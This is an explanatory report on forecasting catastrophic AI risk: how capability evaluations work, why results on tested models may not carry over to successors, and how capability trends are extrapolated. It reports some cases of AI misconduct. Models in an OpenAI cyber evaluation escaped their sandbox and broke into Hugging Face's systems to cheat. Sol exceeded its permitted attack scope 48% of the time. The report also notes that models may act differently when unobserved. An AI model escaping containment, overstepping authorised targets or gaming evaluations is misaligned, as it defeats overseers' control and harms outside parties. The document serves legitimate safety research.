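# Forecasting rare, severe risks from AI: why tests of today's models may not hold for their successors

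## What a capability evaluation measures and what a risk forecast adds

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Government institutes and specialist firms run similar tests. These tests, usually called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do when people try to get its best performance. A risk forecast estimates how likely a harm is over some future period, and that may depend most on models that don't exist yet.

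Suppose a laboratory tests model A for how much it could help with cyberattacks, finds it below the level the laboratory considers dangerous, and releases it. Four months later the laboratory releases model B. The evaluation is still correct about A, but it is much harder to say what it shows about B. Yet anyone who planned defences or wrote rules between the two releases had to assume something about B.

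A faster version of this happened in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated July 9, rated the new model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber capability but below Critical, the top level on the company's scale. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 report, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

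### How a laboratory runs an evaluation

To design a capability evaluation, a developer first has to decide which harm it worries about, who might cause it, and which step an AI model could make easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each area of concern, the company then sets a threshold at the level of ability where it judges that a model could contribute seriously to a severe harm. Cybersecurity has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes an existing bottleneck, for example by automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved, or if it can devise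 and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. The company must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require the same skills. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used 63 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a flawed program and retrieve a hidden string of text. The company picked puzzles that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved, because newer models had mastered most of its older set. To test for the Critical level, it ran a much more open-ended exercise, VulnLMP, in which the model spends days at a time looking for flaws in real, widely used software, including browsers. A crash counts only as a lead unless the model also produces proof of impact that a separate system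 confirms.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of current practice, describes two other designs. In the less resource-intensive one, a developer compares a new model's scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. In the more resource-intensive one, novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model. All of these designs depend on the proxy resembling the real thing, and it may not. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), benchmark scores mix the ability being tested with quirks of the test environment, so a model may excel at a test without having the skill, or fail it because of an incidental obstacle.

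Elicitation comes next. Testers use prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI runs the model on its highest settings, in a version that almost never refuses a request, with the best available scaffolds (software around the model that lets it use tools and work in steps). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how much a scaffold can change the result. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

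The evaluation then produces one or more scores. OpenAI reported that Sol solved 96.7% of the capture-the-flag puzzles, well above the company's threshold for High. In VulnLMP, Sol kept up research campaigns for days and gained partial control over some programs, but it never produced a complete working attack on a real target. OpenAI attributed this failure to poor judgement, mainly about which leads deserved more work.

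The last step is to compare the scores with the threshold. The threshold describes a real-world ability, but the scores measure performance on a proxy, so the developer needs a rule for relating the two. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, and a group of its leaders then weighs all the evidence and recommends a decision. Some indicative thresholds are based on human performance. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the threshold was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates, and Sol scored 48.0%. Other thresholds are based on opinion. For a task of picking the one protein that binds out of five candidates, OpenAI chose 30% after surveying 20 experts and consulting its own staff. The Frontier Model Forum considers translating scores into real-world danger one of the hardest parts of the process.

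### What the result covers

The July finding on Sol means only that this model, as set up for the test, did not show Critical cyber capability on that date. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools that appear next year, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. For this reason, some developers treat a result as valid only for a limited period.

OpenAI extended its finding about Sol to Terra and Luna, the smaller members of the GPT-5.6 family, ruling out Critical capability in both because they scored lower than Sol on the proxy tests. That inference from a stronger model to weaker ones is reasonable, but it doesn't work from a weaker model to a stronger one, and successors are usually stronger. A successor is a later model, or a materially changed version of the same model, that was not the one tested. GPT-6 Astra is a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and so is Sol itself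 once OpenAI lets customers retrain it. OpenAI's framework requires new tests after such changes, or after the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if the old report no longer reasonably applies as a result.

Even for the tested model, success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but never upper bounds. Developers are less strict, and if a novice using a model still performs far below an expert on a step that an attack requires, they treat this as evidence that the step remains an obstacle. The two positions are closer than they seem when the concern is human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart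 accept that a failure could, in principle, count as evidence if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, though they doubt that current testers are.

### Four questions that people run together

A capability evaluation measures only what the tested model can do. Arguments about AI risk often shift from that question to what the model tends to do, what a later model will be able to do, or how likely a severe harm is.

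A model's ability to cause harm can rise while its tendency to do so falls. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave both Sol and Astra a set of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 and Astra 86. OpenAI separately measured how often each model, facing a difficult or impossible task, went beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra in none of the cases. The figure for tendency comes from a single test that OpenAI built itself, and a model might behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

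Dangerous ability and unwanted behaviour can also combine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the incident as a case in which each made the other more dangerous. Musheno still treats them as separate, because a malicious user can do harm with a perfectly obedient model.

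Any forecast about a later model has a lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. A forecast made in July about September's models has a lead time of two months, which was enough for a large change in one test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its update GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, all with their cyber safeguards switched off.

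The previous step, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, was much smaller. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put Sol's average cost per success at the same level as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Astra's gains over Sol were uneven. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for Sol, and neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest tier. Forecasters cannot tell from a single score for the older model whether the next step will be large or small.

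The likelihood of a severe harm depends on more than the model. In CSIS's account, a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor when AI's help, added to the money, skill, materials and access the actor already has, is enough to carry it out. The same help matters far more to a well-equipped laboratory than to an amateur. Musheno cites two biology results that show how large the gap between ability and harm can be. In one study, non-experts who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people did multi-stage work in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they finished.

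To turn an evaluation result into a probability, a forecaster has to combine the model's effect with other quantities. The Frontier Model Forum lists the number of people who could act, the likelihood that they try, and their chance of success in real conditions. In an invented example, 10,000 people have the means, one in 10,000 of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, which gives an average of one success a century. If a model raises the success rate to one in ten, the average rises to one success a decade. An evaluation informs only the success rate, and the Forum acknowledges that no agreed method exists for the rest.

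This report concerns tail risks, meaning the chance of rare and very large harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a whole country's electricity. Small and frequent harms are much easier to forecast. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. When the company checked the method on GPT-5.5, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of violation. A catastrophe that has never happened can't be forecast this way, because there are no past conversations to replay.

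### Two views of the next model

Some forecasters hold that capability grows along measurable trends, so forecasts over short lead times are good enough to act on. OpenAI reasoned this way in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's figures for a capture-the-flag exercise, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue on that path and began planning as though each new one could reach the High level, which did not require predicting an exact date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a more formal approach. It puts the results of many tests on a single scale and extends the trend for the best models three years forward, though it calls this forecast naive and allows that the trend may already have changed. On this view,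 a test that every new model passes easily is a measurement problem that a better scale can fix.

Others hold that new models differ from old ones in ways the old tests could not show. Barnett and Thiergart object that forecasting from evaluations assumes a precursor, a weaker or partial ability, will appear before the dangerous one and early enough for testers to notice. They see no good reason to count on this, since a new training method could produce both at once. The sceptics can also cite *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which describes a method that predicts newer models' abilities about half a year ahead from the results of older tests. The method underestimated the mathematical ability of the first models trained to reason at length.

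The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI had defined a Critical level well before it had a model that reached it, and had publicly and correctly predicted that cyber capability would keep rising. But Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI, which builds such tests professionally, had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

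## The argument from a tested model to an untested successor

AISI's expectation about Zero Energy depended on a step from models it had tested to models it had not. Developers take the same step when they treat a reassuring result on today's model as a reason to go ahead with the next one, and they rarely write out what they are assuming. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, tried to do it for them. They list three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. Boiled down and put in order, the assumptions make an argument with four premises:

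1. The tests found the most that the tested model can do.
2. Precursors appear before the dangerous ability, and the tests would catch them.
3. The successor's gain over the tested model is no larger than some known amount.
4. The distance from the tested model to the danger threshold is greater than that amount.

If all four hold, the successor is safe in this respect.

Suppose a scale measures skill at cyberattacks, with the danger threshold at 80. If model A scores 50 and no successor can gain more than 20 points, model B will reach 70 at most. But if the testers missed 15 points of A's ability, A was at 65 and B could reach 85. The successor is safe if M + e + G < T, where M is the measured score, e the ability that the testers missed, G the largest possible gain and T the threshold. Premise 1 is that e is zero, premise 3 is the source of G, and premise 4 is the resulting inequality,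 M + G < T.

Premise 2 is needed because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model was to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and AISI could not tell from that score whether the model was close to succeeding or far from it. A precursor is easier to measure, so measuring one can distinguish the two cases.

Even a sound argument of this form covers only harms that somebody thought to test for. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that human experts miss.

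### The tested model's limit

Premise 1 is easiest to defend when the worry is human misuse, because testers then only have to get more out of the model than an attacker would. They can use a version without safety training and retrain it, while the public gets only monitored access. This approach works better against amateurs than against governments, and it stops working if someone steals or publishes the weights. It also doesn't help with a model that might act on its own, since the model could use abilities that no human tester knew how to bring out.

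Testers also run out of budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let them use far more computing than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the allowance from the usual level of about 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to five million, and let models submit up to 999 answers. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on that benchmark and on tests of mathematics, cybersecurity and work at a computer's command line. Gains were weaker on some of the other benchmarks.

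If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has levelled off is better support for premise 1, although a time limit or a cap on turns can also flatten the curve. Some of the gains came from telling the model whether each answer was right. Many real users couldn't do that, but a hacker usually can, by checking whether the attack worked.

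McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, which suggests that a test with a fixed budget can understate each generation by more than the last. In that case, a developer who used such tests to measure the previous gain between generations would underestimate it and carry the mistake into premise 3. If the tests understated every model by the same amount, the error would cancel when the developer compared generations.

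The ability that a test misses can also be larger than the gain from one model to the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites work by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. METR found that changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes of model version on certain multi-step tasks.

### Precursors

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubted that precursors would reliably come first, but they allowed that a model would probably learn basic programming before it could write code with a well-hidden back door. Better evidence has come since from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which followed 91 small tasks through the training of models from four families. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Different models learned the tasks in much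 the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The combined tasks are a closer test of premise 2. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination emerged no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it emerged before at least one part, and in three of those before both, so a tester who waited to see both parts before worrying about the combination would have been too late. The tasks were easy and the models fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and nobody has run the same experiment on breaking into a network.

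Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside models for precursors of one ability, continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. This ability depends on an internal component that looks back at the previous token, and the component forms first. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points. The time at which the component formed predicted when each model would gain the ability, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of training. The component also formed before the ability in published models from three families.

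Howe then looked for a counterexample to the rule by inventing a language in which the component was useful for something else. Ten models that could never gain the ability learned this language, and all ten formed the component anyway. Requiring a second signal removed these false alarms. In separate experiments, some monitors that had given early warnings stopped giving them when the training recipe changed.

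A false alarm leads to needless precautions, which can be expensive but aren't dangerous. The argument fails when an ability appears without its precursor, because the developer has taken the missing precursor as a sign of safety. The reversed cases that Liu and colleagues found therefore weaken premise 2 more than Howe's false alarms do.

Even if a dangerous ability never appears before its precursor, the precursor may give no warning. Liu and colleagues and Howe watched abilities appear one after another within a single training run. A developer that tests only finished models could therefore find neither the precursor nor the dangerous ability in model A, and both in model B. This happens if the gap between the two abilities is shorter than the interval between tests, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, or if both abilities appear together. Testing during training helps only when there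 is a gap.

### The next gain and the distance to the threshold

A developer knows its next model's planned computing power, data and changes in method before training begins. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could track these inputs, especially if developers had to report them honestly. Growth rates measured from past models also give a rough estimate of the size of the next gain.

Premise 3 requires more than that, because it depends on the maximum gain and a growth rate gives only the expected one. Anyone who had assumed that the small step from GPT-5.5 to Sol was the largest likely one would have been wrong about Astra eight weeks later. A forecaster could earn trust by being right many times, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that until the company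 trains a model, predicting its abilities is "like a fun guessing game for us".

The maximum also has to cover improvements that need no new model. Better scaffolds and extra training after the main run can raise a model's abilities without much more computing power. A developer that tracks only the size of its training runs will miss these improvements.

Premise 4 is most convincing when the distance is very large. A model that can't write a working program is a long way from attacking a power grid unaided, and no likely error in the other premises would close that gap in one generation. For such models the whole argument is sound enough, even with poor estimates of e and G. As models approach the threshold, those estimates must be much more accurate. By July 2026 OpenAI had already rated Sol as High in cyber capability, with only one level above it.

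It is also unclear how to measure the distance to a threshold, since test scores don't convert neatly into real-world danger. Sol was nowhere near the Critical threshold when judged by finished attacks in VulnLMP. But if it lacked only the judgement to pick the right leads, a modest amount of training might have supplied that.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem, which is that a model can pick up skills from the material it is given. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task looks safe in tests, but with the right documents and examples it might reach the required level in all of them.

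### What developers would have to declare

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make these assumptions public. A developer that relies on evaluations to argue that its models are safe would publish its assumptions and a justification for each, leaving out anything that would give attackers new ideas. Outside experts would review them. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed too much danger, or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. Without a justification, they say, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests it took. They would still run the tests, because the results are informative.

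The less drastic part of this proposal reappears in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which recommends that regulators require explicit boundaries for an evaluation, including the tools and model versions it covers, and evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries. Under such a rule, a developer could still apply a finding about Sol to Astra, but would have to say so and give its reasons.

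Barnett and Thiergart's halting rule would immediately stop the training of the most advanced models. They want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they argue that several of these assumptions can't be justified at present. Someone could accept their analysis of the premises and still reject that remedy. A developer can give up the claim that the next model will be safe and prepare safeguards as though it will be dangerous. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was doing this for the High level. This approach doesn't rely on the four premises, but it requires safeguards that work.

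### Why "it can" carries over and "it cannot" does not

A model's success at a task proves more than a failure would, even about that model, because the claim that it cannot do the task covers every combination of prompts, tools and computing time, including those nobody has tried. The difference is larger for claims about a successor. If model A can break into a certain kind of network, a stronger model B probably can too, assuming only that B has kept A's skills, and testers can check quickly by reusing the setup that worked for A. Concluding that B cannot break in because A could not requires all four premises.

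Models sometimes lose skills. Howe found that the smallest of one family of published models lost much of its ability to continue repeated sequences late in training. A successor that is stronger overall may be weaker at one thing, particularly if its developer has trained it for something else. But a developer that wrongly assumes a successor has kept a dangerous skill will only take unnecessary precautions. So it makes sense to keep a model's safeguards for its successors until tests show that the safeguards aren't needed, and to stop relying on any finding that a model can't do something when a new model arrives.

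Findings from studies of people using AI carry over less well, whether they show that a model can help or that it cannot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, since a different model, task or group of users could change the result. The laboratory study in which 153 people got no significant help from mid-2025 models is good evidence about those models and those people, but poor evidence about what people in a laboratory could do with a model released in late 2026.

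### The extrapolator's circle

Most of these difficulties arise because a developer who relies on model A as a guide to model B has to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, and it seems that only studying B could show this.

Philosophers of science know the problem from animal experiments. Testing a substance on rats helps researchers find out whether it causes cancer in people only if it acts in much the same way in both. But researchers who already knew how it acts in people would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

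One way to justify extrapolating from one case to another is to assume that they are alike unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Under this assumption, people could apply a tested model's results to a successor trained by an entirely new method, simply because nobody had yet had time to discover how the successor differed.

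Steel's own answer is a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the cause produces its effect in the animal. They then compare animals and people only at the steps where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. Late steps are especially useful to compare because, if every effect has to pass through one of them, a match there makes it unnecessary to check the earlier steps.

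Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also caused the same characteristic mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore tell that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

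Suppose a developer makes model B by training A further on long hacking tasks. The two models share most of their training, so Steel's method seems to suit them well. Testers can skip what the extra training is unlikely to have changed and look at the step where A failed. If A was like Sol, that step is choosing the right leads and turning them into a working attack. If B still fails there, it doesn't matter much that B has become better at finding flaws, as long as no attack can bypass that step.

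That proviso is a serious weakness. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) explains that Steel's central theorem is about carrying over a positive finding. It states when a cause that works in rats also works in at least some people. A safety argument has to carry over a negative finding from the tested model to its successor, and it fails if the successor can reach the same result by a new route.

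The larger problem is that B has to exist before anyone can compare it with A. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes explaining an effect that has already happened from predicting one that hasn't. The aflatoxin case called for explanation, since people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Prediction is much harder, as in Khosrowi's example of a plan to hand out free bed nets against malaria. Nets worked in one region, but people in the next might use them for fishing, and data from a place that has never had nets can't show whether they will.

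A forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet is a prediction of this second sort. Once the model is trained, its developer can test it directly, whereas medical researchers can't test a suspected poison on people. The circle is therefore an obstacle mainly before B exists. After that, Steel's method is useful mainly for deciding which tests to run first.

Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the new case in isolation, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes before handing out nets. A developer could do something similar with small models trained by the new method, or with early versions of B saved during training. Such tests could give a warning before B is finished, but too late for anyone who had to plan before training began.

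Shared training is also a poor measure of similarity. Barnett and Thiergart cite research in which relatively cheap improvements after training made models as capable as much larger ones, so two models could share nearly all their training and still differ greatly in ability. Khosrowi lists three ways two populations can differ, and models can differ in all of them. The successor may have more of a skill that the earlier model had. It may get more out of the same resource, as newer models do with large token budgets. Or it may have a way of doing the task that the earlier model lacked. Testing the earlier model more thoroughly would help with the first difference, but much less with the other two.

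Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, conclude that knowledge of mechanisms is highly questionable as a reason for extrapolating but potentially reliable as a reason against it. For developers, this means that a known change in training is a good reason to distrust an earlier finding that a model cannot do something, while a long list of things that have stayed the same is only a weak reason to trust it.

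### Models that learn after release

So far model A has stayed the same until model B replaced it, which is how most current systems work. The developer freezes the weights before release, so people use the same model that the testers saw. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is looking up stored text, and its weights don't change.

A model that kept learning after release could become, in effect, its own successor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons,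 and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users, most of them honest, object when it refuses requests, so it learns to refuse less often. These changes happen without anyone attacking CodeBot or releasing a new version.

The four premises help very little when a model keeps learning. Each update adds almost nothing, so it is easy to set a limit on the gain per update, but that limit is nearly useless because the number of updates is unlimited. Positive findings also become less dependable, because the model could forget things it learned earlier, including its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

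The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and requiring new tests when it exceeds that limit. Measuring from the tested state matters because a rule that allowed a 1% change each day from the day before would allow a sixfold change in 180 days. The Initiative also suggests detailed logs of what the model has learned, and a design that keeps safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't change. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

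In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that the leading models did not yet learn in this way at scale, and the author expected that to remain true for some time. Frozen weights give only partial protection in the meantime, because a model can still pick up skills from the material it is given. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system able to acquire new abilities by itself no longer has a fixed set of abilities to measure.

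If a model that keeps learning were tested all the time, the tests would become part of what it learns from. It might get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

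## Extending a capability trend to later models

Forecasters usually estimate how strong the next models will be from how fast earlier ones improved. They choose a measure of capability, plot the best model's score at each release date, draw a line through the points and extend it. Forecasters can do this before the successor exists, because they need to know only roughly when it will appear. But they have to assume that progress will continue at the same pace, and that the measure will mean the same thing at levels no model has reached.

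Some of these measures grow by a similar factor each year, as money does at compound interest, so forecasters fit the line to the logarithm of the measure. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity doubles. If H0 is the value today and d is the doubling time, the forecast for a lead time of t is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

### Two measures of capability

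The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and defined it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research-engineering tasks, which took from a second to many hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models do well on tasks that take people seconds and badly on tasks that take people days. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve passes 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it might finish one in ten minutes.

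*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, uses 1,324 scores to estimate a capability C for each of 179 models and a difficulty D for each of 38 benchmarks. It does not use the time humans take to complete tasks. The formula is score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale as long as other models' scores link their tests.

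The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force capabilities to follow a straight line over time. The best models' capabilities still rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). For comparison, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The two measures agree quite well. On this scale, one extra unit corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, so 0.55 units a year implies a doubling time of about four months. The ends of the interval for that rate imply doubling times of about 5.0 and 3.4 months. Extending the line three years, to October 2028, gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That range is more than tenfold, even assuming the trend stays straight.

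### Why errors grow with lead time

METR's published doubling times have ranged from about seven months to 3.6 months, apart from some shorter ones for recent years alone. Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 16 hours. The formula gives these forecasts:

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21.5 hours | 28.5 hours | 1.3 |
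| 6 months | 29 hours | 51 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 52.5 hours | 161 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 months | 172 hours | 1,625 hours | 9.4 |

Someone planning for the next three months would make much the same preparations using either column. After a year, however, the model forecast in one column could do a bit more than a week of an engineer's work, while the model in the other could do about a month's. The time horizon would reach 160 hours in 12 months on the faster slope and in 23 months on the slower one.

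An error in today's value multiplies every later forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't grow with the length of the forecast as an error in the doubling time does. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined both kinds of error in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although some estimates average only a few successful attempts and others are guesses. If these estimates were all too high or all too low by the usual difference between one person and another, every model's time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which might change the doubling times.

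Together with the table, this means that for forecasts less than about nine months ahead, a 2.3-fold error in estimating current models' capability would matter more than the choice between the two slopes. Better testing of the current model would therefore improve a six-month forecast more than further argument about the slope would.

### How METR's slope changed

METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time from 2019 onward at about seven months. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR corrected 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It then retested 14 models and recalculated the doubling time.

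Over the whole period the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, but the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measured a slightly different trend.

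New models also changed the slope. By late February, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen to 122.6 days, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1 days, according to *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog. In November, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that pace the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, up from a little over threefold at the original pace.

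A forecaster also has to decide how far back the trend line should start. A line fitted to the long record includes years when developers built models quite differently, and it is slow to show a real change of pace. A line fitted to the last two years shows a change sooner but depends on fewer models, so one unusual release can alter its slope. In January 2026 a forecaster could take a doubling time of 196, 131 or 89 days from the same METR page, each correct for a different period.

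### The top of the scale

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. METR estimated the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The task set contained too few tasks that the model could not do. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when the best models score so high on a test that their results no longer distinguish them.

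METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had been about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so METR's data could not show whether Mythos was a small or a very large advance. This is a serious problem for anyone extending a trend, because the newest points are the best evidence of whether the pace has changed.

Harder tasks would raise the ceiling, but someone has to find out how long people take to complete them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

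Cybersecurity tests gave a clearer picture of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos beat the trend by about seven months, which is longer than the lead time of anyone planning half a year ahead. A defender who had extended that trend would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026, but it arrived in April.

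After a jump like this, progress could return to the old trend line, continue at the old pace from a higher level, or continue at a faster pace. A forecaster can't tell which from one model, and has to choose among them before several more models have appeared.

METR responded to saturation with longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The gains were uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train models by trial and error far more easily where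 a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A trend from such tasks may therefore be a good guide to how well later models will find and exploit software flaws, where success is also easy to check, but a poor guide to harms that depend on long planning and judgement.

### What a step on the scale is worth

A doubling of the time horizon can represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve, which predicted the models' successes better. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult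 for a model than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

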